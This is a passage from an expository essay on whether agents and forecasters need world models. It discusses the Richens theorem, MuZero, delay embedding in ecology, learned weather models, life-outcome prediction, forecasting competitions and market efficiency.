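|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Each push adds two to the goal's depth, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for the result. The opening signal adds one more, so a goal with a hundred pushes has depth 201. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the bound is √(0.42/180), or about 0.048, so the outsider can place the probability between roughly 0.25 and 0.35.

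Greater depth can make up for a lack of skill. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, so that δ = 0.9, still reveals the probability to within 0.05 if its regret bound holds up to a depth of about 1,700. For rare events, however, the error bound can be larger than the probability itself. If the door opened once in a thousand pushes, the bound at depth 201 with δ = 0.1 would be about 0.0033, more than three times the probability. An agent can therefore satisfy the theorem's conditions and know almost nothing about how likely such an event is, which is a serious gap for a forecaster worried about market crashes.

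Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method in one randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random wandering. With goals of depth up to 50, the average error of the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the agents with the least experience and 0.034 for those with the most. Every agent failed some goals completely, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the method still worked well on average. However, the researchers had built these agents with an explicit model and hidden it from the recovery method. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover an existing model, but the claim that agents trained without one develop it still depends on the proof.

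### Agents that look one step ahead

The theorem doesn't apply to an agent that cares only about what happens immediately after its next action. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to bring about the result it wants, but not how likely that is. If the robot must get through one of two doors on its first push, it only needs to know that the left door opens more often than the right. It should push the left door whether the left and right doors open on 30% and 20% of pushes or on 90% and 80%.

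Richens and colleagues prove that no method could recover even rough probabilities from such an agent. They consider an environment where every action has the same effects. Any choice is optimal there whatever the probabilities are, so even perfect behaviour is compatible with any probability between 0 and 1.

Longer goals, unlike shorter ones, force the agent to weigh probabilities against one another. For example, the agent needs more than a ranking of the doors to choose between one lucky opening and four failures in a row.

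### Agents that randomise or cannot see the state

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. It first considers agents that randomise, choosing each action with some probability. The outsider now looks for the value of k at which the agent starts to favour the other bet, which works only if δ is below one half. An agent that tosses a fair coin between the two bets always has at least half the best possible chance of winning, so at δ = 0.5 it satisfies the bound even though its choices give the outsider no information. The estimates are also less precise. For a hundred pushes, with P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, Cifuentes's error bound is about 0.07, compared with 0.048 for an agent that doesn't randomise.

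Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. The original bets each cover many possible sequences. For example, a door can open three times in ten pushes in 120 different orders. Cifuentes instead has the agent choose between just two sequences, such as one opening or four failures in a row. For the sticking door these have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.24, so a perfect agent chooses the opening. If the alternative is three failures in a row, which has a probability of 0.34, it chooses the failures. These two choices show that the door's probability of opening is between 0.276 and 0.318. The theorem is more persuasive as a result, because it no longer depends on agents being good at elaborate bets that nobody would train them to make.

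Cifuentes's extension to agents that can't fully observe their surroundings is harder to interpret. It holds even when every state looks the same, so the agent never knows where it is. He explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so an agent can achieve them as well as possible by wandering at random, and could do so without ever finding out that it had succeeded. The opening bet is the only decision that requires knowledge.

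The result also depends on stating the goals in terms of the true states, which the agent may never see. Cifuentes points out that if the goals concern only what the agent observes, it may not need to know the transition probabilities. He adds that the result might fail if the agent had to achieve its goals quickly. Both points matter for markets, where traders don't see one another's plans, judge their success by prices and profits they can see, and have to act in time. His result about what an agent would need to know to succeed at goals about hidden states therefore doesn't show that a successful trader must know the hidden state of the market.

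### Models that are right only where it matters

An agent with a single objective can plan well with a model that is wrong about most things. The value of a state is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards. To judge an action, a planner adds its immediate reward to the average value of the states it may lead to:

r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

Christopher Grimm and colleagues set out the value equivalence principle in 2020. Under this principle, a learned model is good enough for planning if it gives the same results as the real environment in calculations like this one, for all the policies and value functions the planner will use. The model's probabilities can be wrong as long as the errors cancel out in those calculations.

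Suppose a courier's shortcut has four possible results: early at the front gate (probability 0.1), early at the back gate (0.2), late at the front (0.3) and late at the back (0.4). If an early arrival is worth 10 and a late one nothing, the shortcut is worth 3. A model that puts these probabilities at 0.3, 0, 0.7 and 0 also gives the shortcut a value of 3. All four of its probabilities are wrong, two of them by 0.4, but the courier chooses just as well with it as with the true ones. If a customer will pay only for early deliveries to the back gate, however, the shortcut is worth 2, but the model gives it a value of 0.

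Each new task that treats the results differently rules out more of the wrong models. The four probabilities must add up to one, so three well-chosen tasks are enough to determine their true values. Grimm and colleagues proved more generally that the set of adequate models shrinks as the number of policies and value functions grows, until only the real environment's probabilities remain.

MuZero, the best-known system that learns a model in this way, is trained to predict only rewards, values and moves. It matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess, shogi and Go, although AlphaZero's search used the rules of each game and MuZero had to learn its own model for looking ahead. A planner can therefore become superhuman without its model being trained to reproduce the board. The result doesn't show how much of the board the model leaves out, because a network may keep information it wasn't trained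 to predict.

MuZero is compatible with the theorem of Richens and colleagues. In Go, it is trained only to win. If given the goal of losing by exactly seven points, or of getting a particular group of stones captured before move 100, it might do badly, since it has never had to learn which moves lead to those outcomes. The theorem covers only agents that can switch to such goals on request and still do reasonably well.

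### What the theorems require of a forecaster

The theorem of Richens and colleagues gives strong reason to think that an agent that can pursue many goals over many steps must have some model of state and dynamics. The model can be implicit. An outsider can extract it from the agent's choices, but the agent may never run it forward or use it to plan, and Richens and colleagues don't claim that it does. Richens and Everitt showed in an earlier theorem that an agent also needs causal knowledge to cope with changes in the environment itself.

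How detailed the model must be depends on what the goals mention. In the market of 1,000 people and a new product, suppose that customers can also give the product up and that a seller decides each week whether to advertise. As long as the number of adopters is a sufficient summary, the theorem can treat that number as the state. A seller who can reliably carry out plans such as "reach 600 adopters, then let the number fall to 400" must have learned how the number changes with and without advertising. That takes about a million probabilities for each choice, most of them close to zero, which is a tiny fraction of what a model of all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible lists of adopters would need. The seller would need to know about individuals only if her goals named them, for example if she wanted the television presenter to adopt before the mayor did.

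Richens and colleagues conclude that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its world. Their theorem would imply Hotz's claim that a market predictor must include every rival's computer only if the predictor had goals about the internal states of those computers. An agent that aims only to make money has a much narrower set of goals.

Someone who forecasts a single quantity is even further from meeting the theorem's conditions. A forecaster who publishes the probability of a recession each month chooses no actions and pursues no sequence of goals. Her estimate might come from a regression with no transition function, and none of these theorems implies that it will be less accurate than one from a simulation.

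The theorems become more relevant if she takes questions from anyone. Suppose that, for any current number of adopters, she can give the probability of each possible number next week, both if the seller advertises and if the seller doesn't. Together, her answers are the transition function, whatever method she uses to produce them. If she only forecasts what will happen given the seller's usual habits, her answers can all be accurate without showing what effect advertising has.

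## Mechanistic models against learned patterns in weather, ecology and social data

According to the theorems, forecasting a single quantity doesn't require a model of the system behind it, but such a model might still improve the forecast. Researchers have tested this by comparing mechanistic models, whose equations describe the processes that drive a system, with methods that learn patterns from past data. The mechanistic models have often forecast less accurately, and in one ecological study this happened even though their equations were exactly right.

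### How a true model can lose

The Brier score and log loss both favour the true probabilities on average. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) credits the general proof to the statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery. But forecasters hardly ever know the true probabilities. At best they know the form of the equations and have to estimate the parameters, the numbers in those equations, from a limited sample. A model with the right equations can therefore still lose on average to another model.

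Suppose each outcome equals f(x), a function of some measured conditions x, plus random noise with variance σ². A forecaster fits a model to a sample and predicts a new outcome. Averaged over all the samples she might have drawn, her expected squared error is

σ² + (average prediction − f(x))² + variance of the prediction.

The first term is irreducible error. The second is squared bias, the error that would remain if she averaged the predictions from many samples. The third is variance, which measures how much her prediction would change from sample to sample. Leaving out a real influence usually adds bias, and estimating each extra parameter usually adds variance.

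Suppose a crop's yield depends on 20 parameters, and an agronomist has records of 50 harvests. In ordinary regression, fitting p parameters to n observations adds about p/n of the noise variance, σ², to the expected squared prediction error, so fitting the true model adds 0.40σ². A colleague fits only two parameters, which adds 0.04σ², and suppose that omitting the others adds 0.10σ² in squared bias. Including the noise itself, the expected squared error is 1.40σ² for the true model and 1.14σ² for the two-parameter model, so the smaller model predicts better even though it is false.

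With more harvests, her disadvantage shrinks and his bias stays the same. They draw level at 180 harvests, and at 1,000 her error is 1.02σ² against his 1.10σ². (The p/n rule is for conditions like those already in the sample. Under new conditions the cost of estimation is higher.)

The extra error comes from estimating parameters, so a mechanistic model avoids it if its parameters are already known. A physicist can include gravity without estimating its strength from weather data. The number of parameters is also an unreliable guide to error in large neural networks, which can have more parameters than observations and still predict well, so researchers have to measure their error on data not used for training.

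Election forecasts show how much estimating a model's weights can reduce its accuracy. *Accuracy gains from conservative forecasting* tested 19 published regression models on 154 elections, moving their fitted weights towards equality. This usually reduced the out-of-sample error, by between 3% and 8%. Moving the weights halfway reduced it by 7% on average. The influences on an election are surely not equally strong, but using equal weights avoids having to estimate them from a handful of past elections.

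### Forecasting a population from its own past

In ecology, the main rival to mechanistic models is delay embedding, which forecasts a population from its past counts, without equations for births, deaths or predators. Suppose an ecologist counts the rabbits on an island every year but never the foxes. The rabbit counts still contain information about the foxes. This year's count of 500 rabbits could come from a growing population with few foxes or a shrinking one with many. If there were 400 rabbits last year, the population is growing and foxes are probably scarce.

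To use the method, the ecologist chooses how many counts to combine, E, and the gap between them, τ. Each year in her record then becomes a point,

(x(t), x(t − τ), …, x(t − (E − 1)τ)).

She represents the present by two counts a year apart, as the point (500, 400). She searches the record for the nearest points and looks up the count that followed each one. Suppose the three nearest are (505, 405), (490, 395) and (520, 420), and the following counts were 620, 590 and 640. She gives closer matches more weight, so she averages these counts with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and forecasts 615 rabbits for next year.

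The mathematician Floris Takens justified this approach in 1981. He showed that if a deterministic system's long-run behaviour can be described with d dimensions, more than 2d past values of almost any one measurement are generally enough to identify its full state. His result assumes perfect measurements and no random disturbances, conditions that ecological data never meet. The record must also be long enough to contain past sequences that closely match the current one, and these become rarer as the number of values in each sequence increases.

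*Noise, nonlinearity, and model-free prediction* (SBM, 2018) points out that some apparent randomness in ecological data comes from unmeasured variables. Two years with 500 rabbits can be followed by quite different outcomes because the number of foxes differed. Delay embedding can make part of this apparent noise predictable.

Delay embedding keeps track of a state and how it changes, although ecologists call it "model-free" or "equation-free". Recent counts stand in for the state, and the record of what followed similar counts stands in for the dynamics. This is an implicit world model, much like the parity bit that tracks the flashing lamp. If delay embedding beats a mechanistic model, it shows that a forecaster can do without the equations and without measuring the foxes, but she is still using a state.

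### The correct model against delay embedding

In *Model-free forecasting outperforms the correct mechanistic model for simulated and experimental data*, Perretti, Munch and Sugihara (2013) tested mechanistic models under conditions that seemed to favor them unfairly. They generated artificial data from four population models, so they knew the true equations. In each of 100 replicates, they fitted the correct model to 50 years of data and tested its forecasts on the next 50. They also used laboratory data on flour beetles.

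The fitting method was Markov chain Monte Carlo, a standard technique that mostly samples parameter values that fit the data well. It often settled on values far from the true ones, and the correct models then forecast poorly. Delay embedding gave the most accurate short-term forecasts, although it used the history of only one of the system's variables.

Hartig and Dormann (2013), in *Does "model-free" forecasting really outperform the "true" model?*, blamed the fitting method. They took the simplest of the four models, the logistic map. In this model the next population is

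N(t + 1) = r N(t) (1 − N(t)/K),

multiplied by a small random disturbance. Here r is the growth rate and K sets the scale of the population. At r = 3.7 the model is chaotic. Without the disturbance, populations that start at 0.300 and 0.303 of K are at about 0.75 and 0.53 ten steps later.

This sensitivity can make the true growth rate look wrong. A long simulation with the correct r soon diverges from the data. After that, the simulated and observed values are like unrelated draws from the same distribution, so they typically differ by √2 times the standard deviation of the data. With a false, lower r, the simulated population settles near the average, so its typical error is only one standard deviation. An ecologist who fits the whole record at once will therefore tend to choose the false value and attribute the real fluctuations to measurement error.

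Hartig and Dormann split the 50-step record into ten pieces of five steps and let each piece have its own starting value. Five steps are too few for the simulations to drift far from the data. The estimates of r became almost unbiased, and the short-term forecasts were more accurate than those Perretti and colleagues had published for the model-free methods. However, Hartig and Dormann did not run those methods themselves, and they tested only the logistic map, conjecturing that the other three models would behave the same way.

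Their √2 also implies that, even with exactly the right parameters, one run of a chaotic model is a worse long-range forecast than the historical average. This doesn't contradict Gneiting and Raftery, because one run is not the model's full forecast. If the forecaster starts many runs from slightly different points and averages them, the result approaches the historical average as the horizon lengthens. Weather centres run ensembles of forecasts for much the same reason.

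Perretti and colleagues replied that no ecologist ever has the true model, and called the assumption that one does "the true model myth". In their example, a fitted logistic model was stable although the true dynamics were often chaotic, and delay embedding had a much lower forecast error. This is a fair point about real populations, because a model with the wrong equations has a bias that no fitting method can remove. But their original claim was that even the correct model forecasts worse than model-free methods, and for the logistic map Hartig and Dormann showed that a better fitting method removes most of that problem.

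*Hybrid modeling and prediction of dynamical systems* describes the usual model for the beetle data. The model tracks larvae, pupae and adults and accounts for beetles eating their young, but the paper notes that it only approximates their life cycle. *Forecasting and uncertainty quantification* combines mechanistic equations with delay embedding on data of this kind and suggests reasons why the combination may forecast better than either alone.

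Mechanistic models can also be easier to check. *Why preferring parametric forecasting to nonparametric methods?*, a later paper in the same dispute, recommends simulating data from the fitted model and comparing them with the real data. If the two are similar, further simulations show how uncertain the forecasts are. At the time, delay embedding had no comparable test to show when it was unreliable.

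### Wild populations and epidemics

In tests on real populations, each approach has sometimes predicted better. According to Quanta Magazine (2015), delay embedding, with the help of sea surface temperatures, predicted the 2014 run of salmon in Canada's Fraser River more precisely than any other method. But on the long record of Canadian lynx numbers, a predator–prey model did better than a standard statistical one. *Using predator-prey models on the Canadian lynx series* (2012) reports that the statistical model had more than twice as many parameters, so including the mechanism reduced the number to estimate, the opposite of what happened with the crop. When fitted to the first 80 years, statistical models of that type produced forecasts for the next 34 that quickly flattened out near the average.

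Adding interactions between species can help too. *Beyond single-species models*, a study of desert rodents, found that a model with interactions forecast better in most tests than one that treated each species separately. It did slightly worse when its training data ended just before a drought rearranged the community. By contrast, *The ecological forecast horizon, and examples of its uses and determinants* cites a comparison in which the best forecast for some wild populations was the last count.

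Epidemics test more directly whether a forecaster must model individuals. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* generated outbreaks with Covasim, an agent-based model that simulates individual people. It then compared how well 14 forecasting models, some statistical and some mechanistic, predicted hospital cases 7 and 14 days ahead. Each model was the best at some point and the worst at another. In *Inference of transmission dynamics and retrospective forecast of invasive meningococcal disease*, however, mechanistic models gave better point forecasts than a standard statistical method at every horizon from one to six months, although they still greatly underpredicted an unusual peak in February 2008.

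A more accurate forecast can also lead to a worse decision. *The Forecast Trap* gives examples from fisheries in which a manager who picks the model with the best forecasting score ends up with less fish or less profit than one who picks a model with a worse score. The score measures how well a model predicts under the fishing levels that occurred, but the manager needs to know what would happen under other levels.

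### Physics and learning in weather forecasting

Weather is the best-controlled comparison, because both kinds of forecaster predict the same quantities from nearly the same starting information, and the outcome is known within days. A physics-based system divides the atmosphere into a grid of cells and steps the equations for air, heat and moisture forward in time. It uses approximate formulas for anything smaller than a cell, such as an individual cloud. A learned system uses a neural network to make the step,

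x(t + Δt) = NN(x(t)),

where x is the state of the whole atmosphere and Δt is usually between 6 and 24 hours. The network learns this step from about 40 years of past weather, and its output becomes the input for the next step.

Both systems have a world model that keeps a state without tracking individual molecules. They differ mainly in whether people wrote the dynamics or a network learned them.

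Learned weather models overtook physics-based ones on most standard measures within about two years. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, published in 2023, was more accurate than the main forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on about 90% of 1,380 combinations of variable, altitude and time ahead. DeepMind's GenCast, published in 2024, produces a range of possible forecasts where GraphCast produces one, and it beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on about 97% of 1,320 such combinations. In February 2025, ECMWF began running its own learned system, AIFS, daily alongside its physics-based one, and reported gains of up to 20% on some measures. Once trained, a learned system also runs 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than a physics-based one, according to *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026).

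Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested whether this lead extends to tropical cyclones. They compared learned ensembles with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on 178 storms, measuring how much probability each forecast gave to the storm's actual location. GenCast did better than the physics-based ensemble on 68% of the storms from 2021 to 2023 that they could score. FGN, a newer DeepMind system, did better on about 90% of 41 storms from 2025. These scores cover only the ensemble members that produced a cyclone matching the real one, but the learned systems also produced a matching cyclone more often.

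But their peak winds were too weak, and the physics-based ensemble was closer to the reference data. Some of this bias may come from the training data, because the main dataset, ERA5, underestimates the strongest winds in cyclones. Further training on ECMWF's operational data did not remove the bias.

FGN also seems to have learned how wind and pressure are related in a cyclone, where stronger winds go with lower central pressure. Its training scored each variable at each location separately, so it never directly rewarded the right combination of the two. Chalumeau and colleagues nevertheless found that, once they corrected for errors in intensity, wind and pressure varied together much as they did in the reference data.

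### Where the training data come from

ERA5 is a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather on a complete grid. Instruments don't measure the whole atmosphere, so ECMWF fills the gaps with a physics-based model. It runs a short forecast, corrects it with observations, and starts the next one from the corrected state. Learned systems trained on ERA5 therefore depend on physics-based modelling for their examples, and usually also for the starting state of a new forecast, which is produced in a similar way.

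The success of learned systems therefore shows only that a network can perform the forecasting step better than hand-written equations can, not that a forecaster could have reached this point from raw observations without any physics.

Forty years of data is a short record for learning to forecast the weather. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an older estimate that forecasting from data alone would need about 10³⁰ years of it. That estimate assumed a forecaster would search the past for a close match to today's whole atmosphere. A neural network doesn't need such a match because it learns a smooth rule for how weather changes, and it can apply what it learned from a storm in one region to a similar storm in another.

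### A network that had never seen a strong cyclone

In 2025 Y. Qiang Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of FourCastNet, an early learned weather system, on data from 1979 to 2015. One version used all the data. Another excluded every cyclone of Category 3 or above worldwide, and others excluded such storms only in the North Atlantic or only in the western Pacific. The researchers then tested all the versions on Category 5 storms, the strongest class, from 2018 to 2023.

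All the versions forecast global weather about equally well. But the version trained without storms stronger than Category 2 could not forecast the Category 5 storms accurately, so it had not learned to extrapolate from weak storms to strong ones. The versions trained without strong storms in only one ocean could still forecast them there with some skill, presumably because of what they had learned from strong storms in other oceans.

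Global scores are a poor test of how well these systems predict strong cyclones. Cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, as Chalumeau and colleagues note, so a network can fail on all the strong ones with hardly any effect on its average error. The success of newer systems on cyclones doesn't overturn the result, because their training data included strong storms. An equation for air pressure should still hold above Category 2, although the approximate formulas for clouds may well become less accurate.

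Other tests also found that learned models do worse than physics-based ones on rare weather. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather, a learned system from Huawei, was better than physics-based models at predicting cyclone tracks overall from 2020 to 2024, but worse on the rare storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. In 2026 Zhongwei Zhang and colleagues reported that physics-based models also outperform learned ones on record-breaking extremes.

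### How learned systems treat small errors

In a physics-based model, the smaller a difference between two starting states, the faster it grows at first. Tiny disturbances in storm clouds grow into differences between whole weather systems within days. Meteorologists call this the butterfly effect in the strict sense, and it limits how far ahead anyone can forecast, however precisely they measure the starting state. In 2023 Tobias Selz and George Craig found that the machine-learning model Pangu-Weather did not reproduce this effect.

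Chen and colleagues looked for rapid early growth of small-scale differences in four newer systems designed to produce ensembles. They started five-day forecasts from one date in June 2021 and measured how far the 50 members of each ensemble diverged. The differences spread from small scales to large ones over time, as they should, but the rapid early growth at small scales was missing. NeuralGCM, which combines physical equations for large-scale motion with a learned part for the rest, failed most clearly. At a scale of about 400 kilometres, the variance of the winds across its members started at less than a tenth of the physics-based ensemble's and remained lower throughout. The other three began with about as much small-scale spread as the physics-based ensemble, which left little room for growth at that scale, so the test is less informative about them.

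Neural networks can forecast the weather accurately without reproducing the butterfly effect, the rapid growth of small errors. Hassanzadeh and colleagues argue that both results occur because the training data leave out small and fast processes. They tested this on the Lorenz 96 system, a simplified atmosphere, with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. They trained some networks on only the slow variables at long intervals, similar to the data used for real weather networks, and others on all the variables at the shortest interval. The networks trained on complete data reproduced the butterfly effect, but their errors in forecasting the slow variables were about seven times as large.

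The networks with incomplete data had learned the average effect of the fast variables but not their volatility. Errors in the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly in these networks than in the true system, which allows a longer forecast horizon. Israeli and Goldenfeld found something similar in cellular automata, where a summary of the cells can follow a more predictable rule than the cells themselves. In weather, though, the summary is only approximate, and a network learns the rule.

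Pangu-Weather shows the same trade-off. Its four separate networks step forward by 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran each one continuously, the 24-hour network stayed useful for 9.3 days and showed no butterfly effect. The 1-hour network showed error growth closer to that of a physics-based model but was useful for only 2.0 days. This is weaker evidence than the Lorenz experiment because the 1-hour network takes 24 steps for every one the 24-hour network takes, and each step adds some error.

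They also trained a network to predict the previous day's weather. A physics-based model run in reverse becomes unstable almost immediately, because friction and mixing destroy information about the past. The network, however, stayed skilful for 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future for its forward counterpart. These networks have therefore learned a smoother and more reversible system than the real atmosphere. That system is the better model for predicting large-scale weather a few days ahead, but Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspect that the missing processes may matter more for climate projections over decades, and perhaps for extremes too.

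### Predicting how families will fare

In the social sciences, neither approach has come close to the accuracy of a weather forecast. The best-known test is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020. It used data from a long-running study that had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child around 2000. The organisers gave 160 teams almost 13,000 variables about these families, from the birth up to age nine, and asked them to predict six outcomes at age 15: the child's school grades and perseverance, and whether the household had suffered material hardship, been evicted, had a layoff or taken part in job training. The organisers held back the outcomes for some of the families and scored the teams on those.

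Some teams built models from theory and earlier research, while others began with as many variables as possible, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, which reanalyses the challenge. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A regression with only four variables did almost as well: the mother's education, marital status and race, and an earlier measure of the outcome or something close to it.

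Explaining 5% of the variation hardly helps in predicting rare outcomes. About 6% of families in the training data had been evicted, so giving every family a 6% chance yields an expected Brier score of 0.06 × 0.94, or 0.0564. A model that explains 5% of the variation lowers that to 0.0536.

The bias and variance argument can explain why using thousands of variables improved so little on using four, but probably not why all the teams predicted so poorly. Their predictions were much closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. If unstable estimates had been the main problem, such different methods would have produced more varied predictions. It seems more likely that the data lacked the information needed to predict the outcomes well.

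For *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* (2024), Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 carefully chosen families from the study to find out what was missing. They concluded that we should expect poor predictions in many tasks of this kind, even with complex algorithms and large datasets.

A different kind of data may help more than a more complex method. *Large language models predict cognition and education* used language models to predict cognitive ability and education from essays that British children born in 1958 wrote at school. The predictions were about as accurate as, or more accurate than, those from genetic data or expert assessment. These outcomes may be easier to predict than an eviction, though, and the results come from one generation in one country.

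In economics, the answer depends on the forecast horizon. Central banks use structural (DSGE) models, which derive the behaviour of an economy from the decisions of households and firms. *Do DSGE Models Forecast More Accurately Out-of-Sample than VAR Models?* compared one of these with several statistical models and found that simple regressions on a variable's own past were typically most accurate at short horizons, and the structural model at long ones. Even structural models usually represent millions of households with a single typical one.

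### Simple and complex methods in the M competitions

The forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has organised the M competitions, a series of open contests, since 1982. Entrants forecast large numbers of time series, such as sales or economic indicators, and the organisers compare the forecasts with what happened. For decades the main lesson was that simple methods do as well as complicated ones. A typical simple method, exponential smoothing, forecasts from an average of past values weighted toward recent ones.

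The M4 forecasting competition in 2018 used 100,000 time series. All six entries that relied purely on machine learning did worse than an average of three simple methods, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020). The winner combined exponential smoothing with a neural network that learned from many series at once, and was nearly 10% more accurate than that average. The runner-up used machine learning to decide how much weight to give each of several statistical methods.

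Two years later, in M5, machine learning won outright. Teams forecast daily sales at Walmart across 42,840 series, ranging from one product in one store to the company's total. The best entry was 22.4% more accurate than the best statistical benchmark, a version of exponential smoothing, according to Rahul (2020), in *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony*. Only 7.5% of the teams beat that benchmark.

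Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues (2022), in *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners*, see M5 as strong evidence that complex methods can be more accurate, but doubt the result will repeat. The Walmart data suited complex methods unusually well. The series were closely related, so one model could learn about weekends, holidays and price cuts from thousands of them at once. This is like giving the agronomist far more harvests, so that extra parameters add little error. A firm with one short sales record is still in her colleague's position, and exponential smoothing is probably the better choice.

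None of the leading methods modelled individual shoppers. Their advantage over the benchmarks was greater for sales across a whole state or the whole company than for sales of one product in one store, where a few people's decisions can double the day's sales or reduce them to zero. Past sales contain little information about who will come in.

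## Predicting markets and opponents

Traders change what they buy in response to price forecasts because they can profit from them, whereas Walmart shoppers don't respond to forecasts of their purchases. This makes markets a good test of Hotz's premise that a predictor must model every participant.

Suppose many traders discover that a share priced at $100 today will be worth $110 on Friday. They buy it now, the price rises to about $110, and there is little left to predict. Economists call a market efficient if its prices reflect the available information. In a perfectly efficient market, the price would summarize everything the participants know about the share's value, so studying the participants would add nothing.

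### Why some predictability has to remain

Grossman and Stiglitz argued in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980) that a market can't be perfectly efficient if information costs money. If the price revealed everything, nobody would gain by paying for research, so nobody would do any. The price would then reveal nothing, and someone could profit by doing research.

Their model has a safe asset and a risky one that pays θ + ε. A trader can pay c to learn θ, but nobody can learn ε. Traders who don't pay see only the price, which is an imperfect guide to θ because the supply of the risky asset also varies. A high price could mean good news or a small supply. When few traders pay, the informed ones do well and others join them. Each new informed trader makes the price more revealing, which reduces the gain from paying. The market settles when informed and uninformed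 traders are equally well off.

Grossman and Stiglitz solved this model for normally distributed quantities and one standard attitude to risk. If some traders pay and others don't, their solution gives

1 − ρ² = (e^(2ac) − 1) / n,

where ρ² is the squared correlation between the price and θ, a measures how much traders dislike risk, and n is the variance of θ divided by the variance of ε. Suppose θ accounts for a fifth of the variation in what the asset pays, so that n is 0.25, and ac is 0.01. The price then misses about 8% of the variation in θ. If research costs twice as much, it misses about 16%. Random variation in supply doesn't appear in the formula. More of it hides θ better, which attracts more informed traders until the price is as revealing as before. Grossman and Stiglitz conjectured that markets in general behave like this, but had no general proof.

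Their informed trader makes money without modelling anyone. She buys

(θ − RP) / (aσ²)

units, where P is the price, R is the return on the safe asset and σ² is the variance of ε. The formula contains her own information, her attitude to risk and the price, and nothing about any other trader. The uninformed traders don't model anyone either. They learn from experience what returns have tended to follow each price. The model makes this easy by treating each trader as too small to move the price, but it does show that a trader can profit by knowing something that the price has missed, without knowing how the other traders think.

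### How small an edge can pay

In 1989 the investment researcher Richard Grinold published a rule for how much a small forecasting advantage is worth:

information ratio = correlation × √(number of independent bets).

The information ratio is an investor's average yearly return above a benchmark, divided by the standard deviation of that extra return. If her forecasts have a correlation of 0.02 with the outcomes and she makes 2,500 independent bets a year, the ratio is 0.02 × √2,500 = 1.0. She would then beat the benchmark in about five years out of six, if her returns are normally distributed. Yet her forecasts explain only 0.04% of the variation in the outcomes and get the direction right about 50.6% of the time.

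The square root appears because expected gains add up in full over many bets, while good and bad luck mostly cancel. Over 2,500 bets, the expected gain is 2,500 times as large as on one bet, but the random part is only 50 times as large.

They cancel only if the bets are independent. If the results of any two bets have a correlation of r, then N bets are worth only

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

independent ones. With r = 0.01, a correlation too small to notice between two shares, 2,500 bets are worth about 96, and the information ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.2. Adding more bets hardly helps, because even an unlimited number would be worth only 100.

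The correlation can also jump when many investors hold the same bets. *Why It's Hard to Solve the Market*, an article in the finance newsletter Capital Gains, gives the "Quant Quake" of August 2007 as the standard example. Quantitative funds had spread their money over several strategies, but they had chosen similar ones and financed them with borrowed money. When one fund started selling, prices moved against the others, which then had to sell too. Past returns gave little warning. To see the danger, a fund needed to know how much borrowed money was in the same trades, which is a macro variable, but not how each rival picked its shares.

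### Markets with random traders

Some features of a market don't depend on how its participants think. Gode and Sunder (1993) replaced the human traders in a market experiment with "zero-intelligence" programs that made random bids and offers. The market was a double auction, in which buyers and sellers both name prices and a trade happens when a bid meets an offer. The only restriction was that no buyer could pay more than the good was worth to it and no seller could accept less than its cost. That was enough to bring the market's allocative efficiency, the share of possible gains from trade that traders obtained, close to 100%.

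The restriction blocks every trade that would lose money, so random trading captures most of the available gains. If a good is worth $10 to a buyer and costs a seller $4, any price between the two gives them a joint gain of $6. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* repeated the experiment and found that the result depends heavily on a previously unnoticed detail of the trading rules.

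The result also concerns who ends up with the goods rather than their price. Other economists have argued that prices in these simulations don't settle near the theoretical equilibrium. So Gode and Sunder gave good evidence that an aggregate can be regular without intelligent parts, but a trader couldn't make money by predicting their aggregate.

### How far a large order moves the price

Price impact is closer to what traders need to know. An investor who wants a large number of shares usually splits the order into many small ones, and the price tends to rise while she buys. According to the square-root law, the average rise follows

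I / σ = c √(Q / V),

where I is the rise, σ is the share's daily volatility, Q is the size of the whole order, V is the number of shares that change hands in a day, and c is a constant, usually around one. Suppose a share has a daily volatility of 2% and c is 0.84. Buying 1% of a day's volume raises the price by about 0.17%, and buying four times as much only doubles the rise.

Sato and Kanazawa (2024), in *Does the square-root price impact law belong to the strict universal scalings?*, tested the law with the records of every account on the Tokyo Stock Exchange from 2012 to 2019. They treated a run of purchases, or of sales, from the same account as one large order. They estimated the exponent of Q, which the law says is 0.5, for 2,299 data points (one per share, or two if the share traded both before and after a change to the exchange's computer system). The estimates averaged 0.489, with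 a standard deviation of 0.071. The same method applied to artificial data with a true exponent of exactly 0.5 gave an average of 0.489 and a standard deviation of 0.062, so sampling error can explain almost all the variation between shares.

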